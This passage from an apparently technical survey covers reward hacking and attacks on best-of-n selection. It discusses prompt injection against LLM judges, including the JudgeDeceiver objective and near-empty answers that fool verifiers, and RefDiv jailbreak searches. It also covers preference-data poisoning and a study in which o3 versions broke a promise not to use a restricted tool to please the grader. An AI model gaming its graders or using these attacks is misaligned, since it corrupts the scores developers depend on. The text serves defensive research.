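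The generator trained against Skywork learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of its gain in score came from style, the researchers rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and it fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. Style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because it could come from anything that survives rephrasing.

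Rephrasing had lowered Skywork-7B's scores by only 0.02 on ordinary solutions, compared with 0.17 here. The two tests used Skywork scorers of different sizes, but most likely the gap arose because training produced wording that ordinary solutions rarely contain. Style may therefore raise scores in text optimised for a high score even when it has little effect in ordinary text.

The generator trained against Qwen ended up producing only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so the solution's lowest step score is excellent. Taking the minimum protects against added steps but not missing ones, and every further step is another chance to receive a low score. Another rule wouldn't help here, because all four give a one-step solution the score of its only step. The underlying problem is that the scorer checks for errors but not whether the solution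 makes progress toward an answer.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, saw a similar failure with their own scorer. When they rewarded the generator for the sum of its step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. Using an approximation of the minimum step score instead delayed the gaming until training step 270, when the generator began to produce thank-yous, birthday greetings or nothing at all. The scorer reads a solution from left to right, so its score for a harmless first sentence cannot reflect that nothing follows.

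Before that point, however, training on the minimum had raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%. Tiwari and colleagues used a generator that could solve almost none of its training problems, so there was little correct reasoning for the scorer to reward. Their result shows that the score can rise without accuracy improving, but it probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen on easier problems.

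In best-of-n, an attacker could exploit the Qwen scorer's weakness without training anything. A one-sentence candidate with a score near 1.0 would probably beat full solutions, because each of those has many steps that could score lower. The owner could stop this trick by rejecting candidates without a final answer. The elaborate wrong solutions that scored well with Skywork would be much harder to filter out.

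## Language models as judges of the candidates

The owner of an LLM judge can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas a reward model or process reward model would need retraining. But the judge can also follow instructions that an attacker has written into a candidate.

### Grades, pairwise rounds and a single choice

A pointwise judge, which grades each candidate separately, often gives whole-number grades on a short scale, so several candidates may share the top grade. Suppose an attacker's text always gets 10 out of 10, but three of the 15 honest candidates also get 10. If the system breaks ties at random, it picks the attacker's text one time in four.

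A pairwise judge can run a knockout tournament, which takes n − 1 comparisons. The winner has to win four rounds in a pool of 16 and six in a pool of 64. If the attacker's text has a 90% chance of winning each comparison, and the rounds are independent, it wins the tournament 66% of the time in the smaller pool and 53% in the larger one. In practice it would probably do better, because a trick that works against one rival is likely to work against the next.

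A listwise judge reads all the candidates in one prompt and picks the best. The attacker's candidate therefore has to win only one comparison, but against all the other candidates at once. Judges that compare candidates may favour certain positions in the list, so researchers usually repeat each test with the order changed.

### Candidates that contain instructions

A language model reads its prompt as one sequence of tokens. Headings show where the owner's instructions end and a candidate begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the two differently. A candidate can contain an instruction to choose it, or imitate the layout of the judge's prompt so that part of the candidate looks like a message from the owner. Security researchers call such attacks prompt injection.

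Simple attacks often work. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise experiments by Maloyan and Namiot on five judges and four tasks, in which a plain order to ignore the grading instructions worked better than an elaborate attack that flooded the judge with complex words. Average success rates were 50% to 68% against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. An attacker who can only write a candidate answer should expect a lower success rate, because attacks through the judge's standing instructions succeeded 15 percentage points more often than attacks through the submitted text.

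A judge's robustness depends as much on its prompt as on the model. The same survey describes RobustJudge, which tested 12 judges against 15 attacks and found that changing the prompt template alone could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. RobustJudge also tested a commercial judge from Alibaba, which resisted the usual attacks, but combining optimised text with a long irrelevant ending raised its average subscores from about 1.5 to over 6.

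*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* reports that a fixed phrase deceives judges that grade each text alone much more easily than judges that compare texts. Phrases as short as four words, found with a small model, led larger judges to give maximum grades whatever the text said. In a comparison, the same phrase has to make the judge choose the first candidate when the attacker's text comes first and the second when it comes second, and a single short phrase rarely does both.

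### JudgeDeceiver

Shi and colleagues overcame this difficulty with JudgeDeceiver, the first attack to optimise injected text against a judge's choice among candidates. The attacker knows the question and the judge's prompt template, controls one candidate and can compute gradients on a judge. The attack adds about 20 tokens to the candidate and adjusts them to minimise

−α·log P(verdict) − β·log P(label) + λ·perplexity

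P(verdict) is the probability that the judge writes a complete sentence declaring the attacker's candidate the best. P(label) is the probability of the single token that identifies this candidate, such as its letter. Perplexity measures how improbable the added text is under a language model. The weights α, β and λ balance these three quantities.

At each step, the attack uses the gradient to find possible replacements for each token and keeps the one that lowers the total loss most. This total covers every position the candidate could occupy in the list, so the text can't depend on a favorable position. Once the candidate wins from all positions against one set of stand-in rivals, the attack adds another set.

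The first version of the paper used 20 questions, each with one bad answer and 50 good ones from ten language models. The judge compared two answers at a time.

| Text added to the bad answer | Chosen by OpenChat-3.5 | Chosen by Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A hand-written sentence of praise | About 10% | About 20% |
| Tokens from GCG, a gradient attack designed for jailbreaks | About 30% | About 40% |
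| JudgeDeceiver | 88% to 89% | 91% to 93% |

The order of the answers explains much of the hand-written sentence's success. On one set of questions, the sentence won 18.8% of comparisons with Mistral-7B as the judge, but it won in both orders only 0.2% of the time. JudgeDeceiver won in both orders 79% to 87% of the time across the two judges.

Larger lists made the attack harder unless the attacker optimised for them. In a test on one question, an attack optimised on lists of four answers succeeded at least 98% of the time in lists of up to four, but only 79% of the time in lists of five. Optimising on lists of five raised the rate to at least 99%. Nobody has shown that this works in the pools of 16 or 64 answers that best-of-n often uses, and optimising on longer lists takes more memory.

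JudgeDeceiver optimises its text for one question and one answer. That suits an attacker who enters a contest or wants an agent to pick their tool for a known task, but it is less useful to one who can't predict what users will ask.

In the final version, Al Masoud and colleagues report average attack success rates between 89% and 99% for four open judges. Text optimised on Llama-3-8B also won 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 88% with Claude 3 Sonnet, so the attacker did not need the target judge's weights.

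#### The three detectors

Shi and colleagues tested three ways to detect the added text and found them all insufficient. Perplexity detection flags candidates that look too improbable, and a windowed version checks short stretches separately so that the surrounding text doesn't mask a strange passage. JudgeDeceiver already optimises against this kind of check, which barely lowers its success rate. In the test on one question, dropping the perplexity term raised the rate only from 97% to 98%.

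Known-answer detection relies on the model's own vulnerability to injected instructions. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) explains that the owner tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. JudgeDeceiver's text may escape detection because it steers a choice between labelled options, and this check doesn't include one. The three detectors missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks.

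### Persuasive wrong answers

A candidate answer can also influence a judge without containing instructions to it. *Can You Trick the Grader?* tested persuasive wording on six sets of mathematics problems and found that it raised the grades of wrong solutions by up to 8% on average. Appeals to consistency had the largest effect, and combining several techniques increased the bias. Larger judges were not much more resistant, and counter-prompts, which are instructions to the judge meant to offset the persuasion, did not remove the effect. Judges that compared two solutions were also susceptible.

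An 8% rise is small compared with the effect of prompt injection. It would raise a wrong solution's grade from 6 out of 10 to about 6.5, still below a correct solution graded 9. Persuasion matters more when the judge already grades a wrong solution almost as highly as the right one. Iyengar found that most judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to competition problems, which suggests that such cases are common.

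Persuasive wording is also harder to filter out than injected instructions. It contains no improbable text, and honest answers can sound confident too.

### Judges that check against a reference answer

Some judges take a question, a single answer and a reference answer known to be correct, and output whether the two answers match. Best-of-n is of little use when the correct answer is already available, so developers use these judges mainly to grade tests and provide rewards in training, rather than to choose among candidates. Having the reference answer should make these judges hard to deceive.

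Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that language model judges often accept answers that contain no solution. They noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The generator's answers had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just a phrase announcing a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was marking them correct.

The researchers then submitted ten near-empty answers to a range of judges on five sets of problems. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings with no solution after them. The table shows how often the judges accepted them.

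| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (7B) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM (32B) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o accepted a blank space 35.9% of the time and the most successful punctuation mark 24.4% of the time. Its highest rate was 53.6%, for a stock opening. The newest commercial judges in the table, Claude 4 Sonnet and o1, are more than a year old, so these rates may not hold for current models.

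One explanation is that the judge solves the problem itself, finds that its own solution matches the reference, and fails to check the answer it was given. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 87.6% to zero on the school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition problems. On a set of general reasoning questions, however, the error fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

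Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote over five verdicts, did not reliably help. This reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average error from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average error from 12.6% to 40.4%.

#### How much Master-RM's extra training added

Zhao and colleagues built Master-RM to resist these answers. They took 160,000 graded examples that other researchers had used to train Multi-sub RM and added 20,000 more, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten test answers. Master-RM agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did.

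The table shows that ordinary training for the task accounted for most of the drop in accepted near-empty answers. Multi-sub RM and the smaller Master-RM both started from Qwen2.5-7B, which accepted 12.6% of these answers. Training on the original examples reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the 20,000 further examples, to 0.1%.

### Searching the judge's own likely words

Ten hand-picked answers can't show how a judge would respond to others. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, therefore searched for new ones automatically. Their judges answer yes or no, and the verdict depends on

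F = z_no − z_yes

where z_no and z_yes are the raw scores that the judge gives to the two words. It accepts an answer when F is negative.

The search starts from 50 questions and uses the judge's own model to find the tokens most likely to begin a solution. It extends the most probable beginnings up to seven tokens, replaces the answer with each string and keeps the strings that make F negative. The search needs no gradients. Because the strings are probable text, a generator could also produce them by itself during training.

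Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose open models on four sets of problems. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string in the collection made the judge accept an answer on more than 90% of the problems where it would otherwise have rejected it. With Llama-3.3-70B on competition mathematics, the most widely successful string worked 32.7% of the time, at least one of the top 70 worked 71.0% of the time, and at least one of all 936 worked 99.85% of the time. The rates for single strings, whose median across the experiments was 30.3%, are therefore the relevant ones for an attacker who can submit only one answer.

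The strings also replaced the whole answer, so a reader would notice that there was no solution. Appending them to a wrong answer is more realistic but worked less well. When appended, at least one string succeeded on 58.1% of problems with Omni-Judge, a specialised grader built on Llama, and on 27.5% with Llama-3.2-3B. The rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges and zero for Master-RM.

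#### Master-RM against the new strings

When the strings replaced the whole answer, Master-RM accepted at least one of them on 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the problem set, and Multi-sub RM did so on 2% to 11%. Master-RM's additional training therefore gave almost no extra protection against these strings. Li and colleagues found the strings by searching other models, so a search aimed at Master-RM itself might find more effective ones.

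In their test, another specialised judge, General-Verifier, accepted the strings on less than 4% of problems in every set. But ten texts that imitated the layout of its prompt, some with a false reference answer, deceived it on 32% of competition problems.

Results for the same judge can also differ widely between papers. Zhao and colleagues found that Omni-Judge accepted a blank space on 49.4% of competition problems, while Li and colleagues reported 0.01% for all ten near-empty answers together. The results may differ because the two teams used different prompts or handled blank answers differently. An owner would have to test the judge with their exact prompt before relying on a published rate.

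#### Do the strings work on judges without a reference?

Li and colleagues ran one test closer to best-of-n, using LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter scorer that grades answers from 1 to 5. LMUnit gave a grade of at least 4 to 37.7% of the answers that human raters had rejected. Adding strings found on a small Llama model raised that share to 80.9%. The test used only 100 examples, but it suggests that the weakness is not confined to yes-or-no verdicts or to judges given a reference answer.

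None of these experiments asked a judge to choose between a near-empty answer and complete solutions. A direct comparison would probably expose the near-empty answer. A pointwise judge grades each answer separately, so a near-empty answer that received the top grade would at least tie for first place.

### Retraining judges on the discovered strings

Li and colleagues used their strings to retrain judges, training each on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the other half included bare strings, wrong answers and strings placed inside plausible solutions. They then tested the judges on strings from other model families and on 3,954 strings from a later search.

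| Judge | Retraining | Deceived by strings from other families | Deceived by strings from the later search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 30.4% | Not given |
| Omni-Judge | Ordinary sample of strings | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge | Equal weight for nine types of string | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 98.3% | Not given |
| Qwen3-30B | Ordinary sample of strings | 0.4% | 10.3% |

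The variety of the training strings mattered more than their number or individual strength. Most of Omni-Judge's training strings were of two types, so an ordinary sample taught it little about the others. Training on ten strings that covered all nine types reduced its error on other families to 4.0%, but training on the ten most successful strings left it at 98.2%. Each result comes from a single training run.

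Qwen3-30B's rise from 0.4% to 10.3% suggests that retraining protects less well against strings from a new search. The number of strings may explain part of the rise, because the judge fails on a problem if any one of the 3,954 strings works.

Filtering can replace retraining for some judges. Removing strings that contained special symbols, conversation markers or words that resemble a verdict lowered Omni-Judge's error from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B, the error fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also caused errors.

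A judge with a reference answer also allows a check that doesn't depend on recognising the attack. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading each answer a second time against a deliberately false reference. An honest answer can't match both references, so an answer that passes both times is probably an attack. A judge that chooses among candidates has no reference to falsify, so this check can't be applied directly to best-of-n.

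#### Generators that find the weakness themselves

Li and colleagues also trained a small generator with Qwen3-30B's verdicts as the reward, without showing it any of the strings. In five of ten runs on competition mathematics, the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Across these runs and ten more on school mathematics, 88% of the wrong answers it approved were empty. The retrained judge approved fewer than 200 wrong answers in every run, and the average number approved on competition mathematics fell from 655 to 42.

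A judge that explains its verdict was no safer. All five runs collapsed when General-Verifier provided the reward instead. Given a solution that broke off before reaching an answer, this judge made up an answer in its explanation and then approved it.

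## Attacks through the prompt, the generator and the training data

Even a perfect scorer can't pick a safe answer if every candidate is harmful, so an attacker who controls the prompt may not need to cause scoring errors. Attackers can also act earlier, by changing what the generator tends to write or what the scorer learns to score highly.

### Prompts that make the candidates alike

RefDiv, the attack by Nahin and colleagues, searches for prompts that leave the scorer with no safe answer to choose. Its genetic algorithm keeps 32 reworded versions of a harmful request, recombines the best, makes small random changes and repeats this 25 times.

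For each version, the attack draws a pool of candidates and measures their diversity by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of token i among all the tokens in the pool. Entropy is low when a few tokens make up most of the text. The attack then adds a fixed set of words typical of a compliant answer and measures how much the entropy changes. If this change, D, is small, the candidates probably resemble compliant answers already. The search keeps the prompts with the highest values of

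−(1 − α)·D − α·H

with D and H on a standardised scale. The weight α rises from 0 in the first round to 1 in the last, so the search first steers the candidates towards compliance and then reduces their diversity.

The researchers compared RefDiv with AutoDAN, the jailbreak whose genetic algorithm RefDiv extends, on 520 harmful requests. In one setting, PairRM, a general preference model, chose among eight candidates. The other setting used Monte Carlo tree search, in which the system repeatedly criticises and rewrites an answer, grades versions with an LLM judge and puts more effort into the promising ones. The table gives the attack success rates.

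| Generator | Best-of-8, AutoDAN | Best-of-8, RefDiv | Tree search, AutoDAN | Tree search, RefDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.3% | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 46.5% | 83.1% | 96.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9% | 92.6% | 90.4% | 98.9% |

RefDiv did clearly better than AutoDAN on Llama and Gemma. AutoDAN already succeeded almost every time on the other two models, which left little room for improvement. All these success rates are probably too high, because any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, even nonsense.

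Drawing more candidates did not help the defender. On Llama, RefDiv succeeded 35.7% of the time with two candidates and 47.3% with 16. Larger pools may have helped the attacker, since the search could evaluate each prompt on more answers. The smallest pool had two candidates, so the experiments don't show whether selection made the system safer or less safe than the generator alone.

Nahin and colleagues also took prompts that had worked on the open models and tried them on five closed ones. Prompts developed on Llama transferred best. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable and o3-mini the most resistant; attacks on o3-mini succeeded at most 34% of the time. An attacker starting from scratch would do worse, because these tests left out every prompt that had failed on the open model. The closed models tested are also well behind current ones.

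Filters on the prompt did not reliably stop the attack. Prompts developed on Llama got past four safety classifiers about 82% of the time on average. The researchers also tested a filter that removed the least probable fifth of prompts, but they pooled prompts from four attacks. Nearly all the removed prompts came from GCG, which produces much less natural text, so the test gives little evidence about whether such a filter could stop RefDiv.

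#### Does low diversity cause the harm?

In principle, similarity between candidates can greatly affect how often a harmful answer is selected. Suppose that a prompt makes each of eight candidates harmful with probability 0.9. If the candidates are independent, the pool contains at least one safe answer 57% of the time, and a good scorer can pick it. If the candidates are always either all harmful or all safe, the pool contains a safe answer only 10% of the time, even though each candidate is just as likely to be harmful as before. The effect reverses if the scorer prefers harmful answers, perhaps because they seem more helpful. Independent candidates then almost guarantee a harmful result, while identical ones produce it 90% of the time.

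The experiments don't isolate this effect. Successful attacks lowered entropy by only 2% to 5% on average, and entropy and success correlated at −0.61 to −0.84 across the four generators. But the search steers towards compliance as well as lower entropy, and steering towards compliance could produce such a correlation by itself if compliant answers have lower entropy. A pool of eight identical refusals would have low entropy, so low diversity can't be harmful by itself. A cleaner test would keep the prompt fixed and make the generator's sampling less random.

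Entropy is also an imprecise measure of diversity. Eight copies of an answer have the same entropy as a single copy, because the share of each token is the same. Entropy can therefore fall because each answer uses a narrower vocabulary, even if the answers have not become more alike.

Changing the scorer gives some evidence about what was left in the pools. With Llama, RefDiv's success rate fell from 46.5% with PairRM to 27.0% with a reward model trained partly on safety ratings, and to 30.1% with a toxicity detector. The search never uses the scorer's output, so the rate probably fell because many pools still contained a refusal and the safety-trained scorers picked it more often. With Gemma, the rate was at least 86.8% with all three scorers, which fits much better with pools that had no good answer left.

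### When selected answers become training data

A prompt attack affects one request at a time, but a scorer's mistake can spread to later requests if developers train the generator on the answers it selected. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version in which developers run best-of-n on each training prompt and train the generator to imitate the winners. They can then repeat the process with the new generator. According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), developers most commonly build preference data in a similar way, by sampling several answers from one model and having a person, reward model or judge pick the better and worse ones.

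In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 contained a flaw that always got the top score, so best-of-16 selected a flawed answer 1.6% of the time. With 10,000 training prompts, about 160 of the winners are flawed. If the generator learns to imitate the winners exactly, one round of training makes the flaw about 16 times as common in its ordinary answers, before any further selection.

A second round starts from that higher rate. If the generator imitates the winners exactly and the scorer doesn't change, two rounds of best-of-16 have the same effect as one round of best-of-256, because each candidate in the second round is already like the best of 16. In general, k rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as one round of best-of-nᵏ. The table also shows a slower case, in which each round of training moves the flaw's frequency only halfway towards its share among the winners.

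| Rounds of training | Flawed answers, exact imitation | Flawed answers, halfway imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 23% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 98% | 37% |

Repeated training can therefore pass the hacking threshold even if each round uses a safe number of candidates. For the invented scorer described earlier, which failed only in the top 5%, quality was highest at n = 4. A second round at n = 4 would have the effect of n = 16, which was worse than returning a random answer.

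Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack that only rewords the grading criteria given to an LLM judge, without touching the generator or its training data. The judge's altered preferences then carry over into models that developers train on its choices.

### Models that score their own answers

The feedback can be stronger when one model both writes and scores the answers, because each round of training also changes the scorer. In self-rewarding training, the model writes several answers to a question, grades them and learns to favour those with higher grades. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could disrupt this by changing only the training questions. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, usually for three rounds with five answers per question. They measured true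 quality by the share of answers that GPT-5 approved.

The re-ranking attack compares the trained model's grades with GPT-5's and favours training questions on which the two differ most, without altering any text. A second attack puts a short preamble before each question. A separate model learns to write preambles that raise the trained model's grades for its own answers while leaving GPT-5's verdict unchanged.

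The paper highlights Llama 3.2 3B, whose quality on a safety task fell from 88.6% to 39.9% with re-ranked questions and to 32.1% with preambles. However, it also fell to 45.4% without an attack, so self-rewarding training itself could account for most of the damage. Llama 3.1 8B provides clearer evidence, since ordinary self-rewarding raised its quality from 89.9% to 92.2%, while re-ranking lowered it to 74.5%. After six rounds, its quality fell to 41.4% with re-ranking and 25.6% with preambles. Qwen 3 4B was much more resistant. With a training method that gives less weight to inconsistent grades, it still scored above 91% after three rounds of either attack.

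A control experiment separated the harm done by wrong grades from the harm done by a deteriorating scorer. The researchers reversed some of the Llama 8B model's correct grades until only 72.1% agreed with GPT-5. Quality fell by about half a percentage point in the first round of training. Over the next two rounds, it fell by another 12.8 points if the model kept grading itself, but by 0.1 points if its original version did the grading. When 17.0% of the initial grades agreed with GPT-5, quality fell by about 30 points in the first round, then by another 48.8 points with self-grading or 6.0 points with grading by the original version.

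#### Protecting the scoring ability

Zhu and colleagues' remedy limits how much training on answers can change the way the model grades. Before each round, it uses gradients on 16 sample answers to find the directions of weight change that would affect the model's verdicts. It then halves the part of every training update that lies in those directions.

Under the re-ranking attack, the remedy raised the Llama 8B model's final quality from 74.5% to 85.2%, still below its starting level of 89.9%. Using the original version as a fixed grader worked slightly better, at 87.7%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the remedy did better, reaching 81.7% compared with 79.4% for the fixed grader. Without an attack, the remedy lowered the Llama 8B model's quality by 0.3 points. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

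The remedy removes changes to the grading whether they are good or bad. During ordinary training, about 45% of what it removed would have improved the model's grading. It also depends on samples from the right task. With samples from the safety task, it only raised quality under attack on general-knowledge questions from 27.7% to 30.5%.

### Generators that aim at what the grader rewards

In all these cases, the generator can learn the scorer's mistakes without any belief that a scorer exists. A more capable generator might form a belief about what its grader rewards and act on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training.

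Researchers trained two copies of each model version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. A late version broke this promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In another experiment on coding style, training an open model to cheat for reward raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

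Højmark and colleagues measured models produced by training rather than candidates in best-of-n. They also implanted the beliefs, whereas a generator in use may have little information about the scorer. A generator with information about the scorer's weaknesses could produce candidates that all exploit the same one. Gao and colleagues excluded this kind of generator from their analysis in 2022.

### False labels in the preference data

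An attacker can also change what the scorer prefers by corrupting the human comparisons it learns from. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who can reverse some of the labels but can't alter the texts. The attacker wants one target, such as a particular answer, to outscore as many others as possible. A simple method is to reverse the labels of comparisons containing the items most similar to the target. Another method uses gradients to choose which labels to reverse, but neither was best in every case.

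| What the reward model scores | Labels reversed | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of a language model's answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews | 1% | 60% to 70% |
| Product reviews | 5% | 100% |
| Movements of a simulated hopping robot | 10% | About 90% |
| Movements of two other simulated robots | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Play in Atari video games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

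The language model's scorer was by far the easiest to corrupt. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the data, which contained many identical or similar answers, so a few reversed labels could change the score of a whole group. In a set of about 30,000 comparisons, 0.3% is roughly 90 labels. The attack hardly affected accuracy on ordinary test data, and none of the three defences they tried on this scorer made a significant difference. They ran this experiment only once because it required so much computing.

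A single annotator could supply that many labels. Wu and colleagues note that 70 people labelled the larger dataset that theirs came from. If each person had labelled an equal share, that would be 1.4% of the labels, over four times what the attack needed. But the attacker in the experiment could choose the most useful comparisons from the entire dataset, while an annotator can only mislabel the ones they receive.

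The difference between 100% and 50% success matters more in best-of-n than in a single comparison, because a text must outscore every rival to be selected. A text with a 95% chance of outscoring each of 15 independent rivals wins a pool of 16 about 46% of the time, while one with a 50% chance against each almost never wins.

#### Poisoned reward models that select among 32 answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues came closer to testing a poisoned scorer in best-of-n. Their attacker poisons the training data with comparisons that favour answers mentioning a chosen company or group in a positive or negative light. The added comparisons made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. The poisoned reward models scored such answers above the originally preferred ones 90% and 88% of the time on average, up from 65% and 22% before poisoning. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a standard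 test would not have revealed the attack.

The researchers then ran three rounds of training. In each round, they used the poisoned scorers to pick the best of 32 answers to each prompt and trained the generator on the chosen answers. In most of their experiments, one round was enough to at least double how often the generator wrote the answers the attacker wanted. The experiments measured how the generator changed, not how often a poisoned scorer would return such an answer to a user.

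The generator had also been trained on poisoned data, which helped the attack because more of the candidates contained what the attacker wanted. This may be why training the generator and the reward model on separate data weakened the attack.

Newer studies don't seem to have directly tested a poisoned reward model in best-of-n. In the closest result, Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of a reranker's training data, and it then ranked the attacker's document first 97% of the time. In a separate test on an LLM judge, poisoning 1% of the data tripled the attacker's score.

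Poisoning may also affect what a model selects more than what it writes. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which two language models were trained on comparisons, 10% of them poisoned to favour answers with a negative view of AI. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned comparisons, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. A scorer only has to prefer a text, not write it, so an attack too weak to change what a generator writes might still corrupt selection if the preference extends to texts outside the training data.

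*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that replacing the learned reward model with fixed rules prevents this attack, because it leaves no preference labels to corrupt. Developers can do this for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but not for judging whether an answer is helpful or tactful.

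## Defences that change how the winner is chosen

An owner who can't fix a scorer can still change the rule for choosing an answer from its scores. Most of the rules below limit how much one very high score counts. This reduces the damage when that score is wrong, but loses some of the benefit when it is right.

### One pool under three rules

The five answers about the price of a jacket show how the main rules differ. Ordinary best-of-n, or hard selection, returns candidate C, whose answer is wrong. Soft selection draws one candidate at random, giving higher-scoring candidates better odds. Penalised selection subtracts points from answers that look unusual, then returns the answer with the highest remaining score. The scores and penalties in this example are invented.

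| Candidate | Answer | Score | Chance under soft selection | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $44 (right) | 1.1 | 9% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | $44 (right) | 2.3 | 30% | 0.2 | **2.1** |
| C | $45 | **2.9** | 55% | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| D | $40 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E | $55 | −0.6 | 2% | 0.3 | −0.9 |

Soft selection returns a right answer 39% of the time, while hard selection never does. But a random choice without any scorer would be right 40% of the time. Penalised selection returns the right answer, B, but only because C looks unusual. If C were written in a more ordinary style, it would win again.

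### Drawing fewer candidates

The simplest defence is to cap n. An owner who has true scores for a sample of answers can estimate the expected quality V(n) for each n and use the n with the highest estimate.

The best cap on n can be low. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, cite an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which real annotators disagree. Quality fell once n passed 16 in that experiment, and once n passed 32 in Jinnai and colleagues' own tests with little training data. They object that a cap also limits how much selection can improve the answer, since a small pool may contain no very good one.

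### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates, scores them and returns candidate i with probability

P(i) = exp(λsᵢ) / Σ exp(λsⱼ)

where sᵢ is its score and the sum covers the whole pool. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches hard selection. The table above uses λ = 1. Unlike hard selection, this rule depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Researchers therefore often convert scores to percentiles first.

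The rule holds up in large pools because it limits how far selection can favour any answer. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no type of answer can become more than

n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−λ))

times as likely as before. This limit never exceeds e^λ, which is 7.4 for λ = 2, however many candidates the system draws. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that the logarithm of the same expression is an upper bound on the KL divergence when the scorer is accurate.

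They also tested soft selection on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A small open model generated up to 256 candidates per prompt, and an LLM judge provided the measure of true quality. With a weak reward model, hard selection made the answers less harmless at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. However, the weak model's results all lay between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalised scale, so the choice of rule made little practical difference. Soft selection also brought only modest gains in the robot experiments described earlier.

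### Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with a random pool size. The system draws a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, generates k + 1 candidates and returns the one with the highest score. The winner's score percentile u then has density

(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1))

Best-of-Poisson's output distribution is very close to the one that soft selection approaches as the pool grows, which has a density that increases exponentially with u. That limiting distribution has the highest average score possible for its KL divergence. When the two distributions have the same average score, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. Best-of-Poisson needs only μ + 1 candidates on average.

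Randomising the pool size can't beat a well-chosen cap, because its expected quality is an average of V(n) over the random pool sizes, and an average can't exceed the highest V(n). Its advantage is that μ can vary continuously, whereas n has to be a whole number.

### Finding the hacking threshold with HedgeTune

Each of these rules has a setting that an owner must choose. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune chooses it from a calibration set of answers that have both the scorer's score and a true score. The true scores could come from an LLM judge or from a reward model that is too expensive to run on every answer. The method has three steps:

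1. Convert the scorer's scores to percentiles.
2. Estimate how expected true quality changes as the setting increases.
3. Find the setting at which this change is zero.

For hard selection, the last step means solving

∫₀¹ q(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

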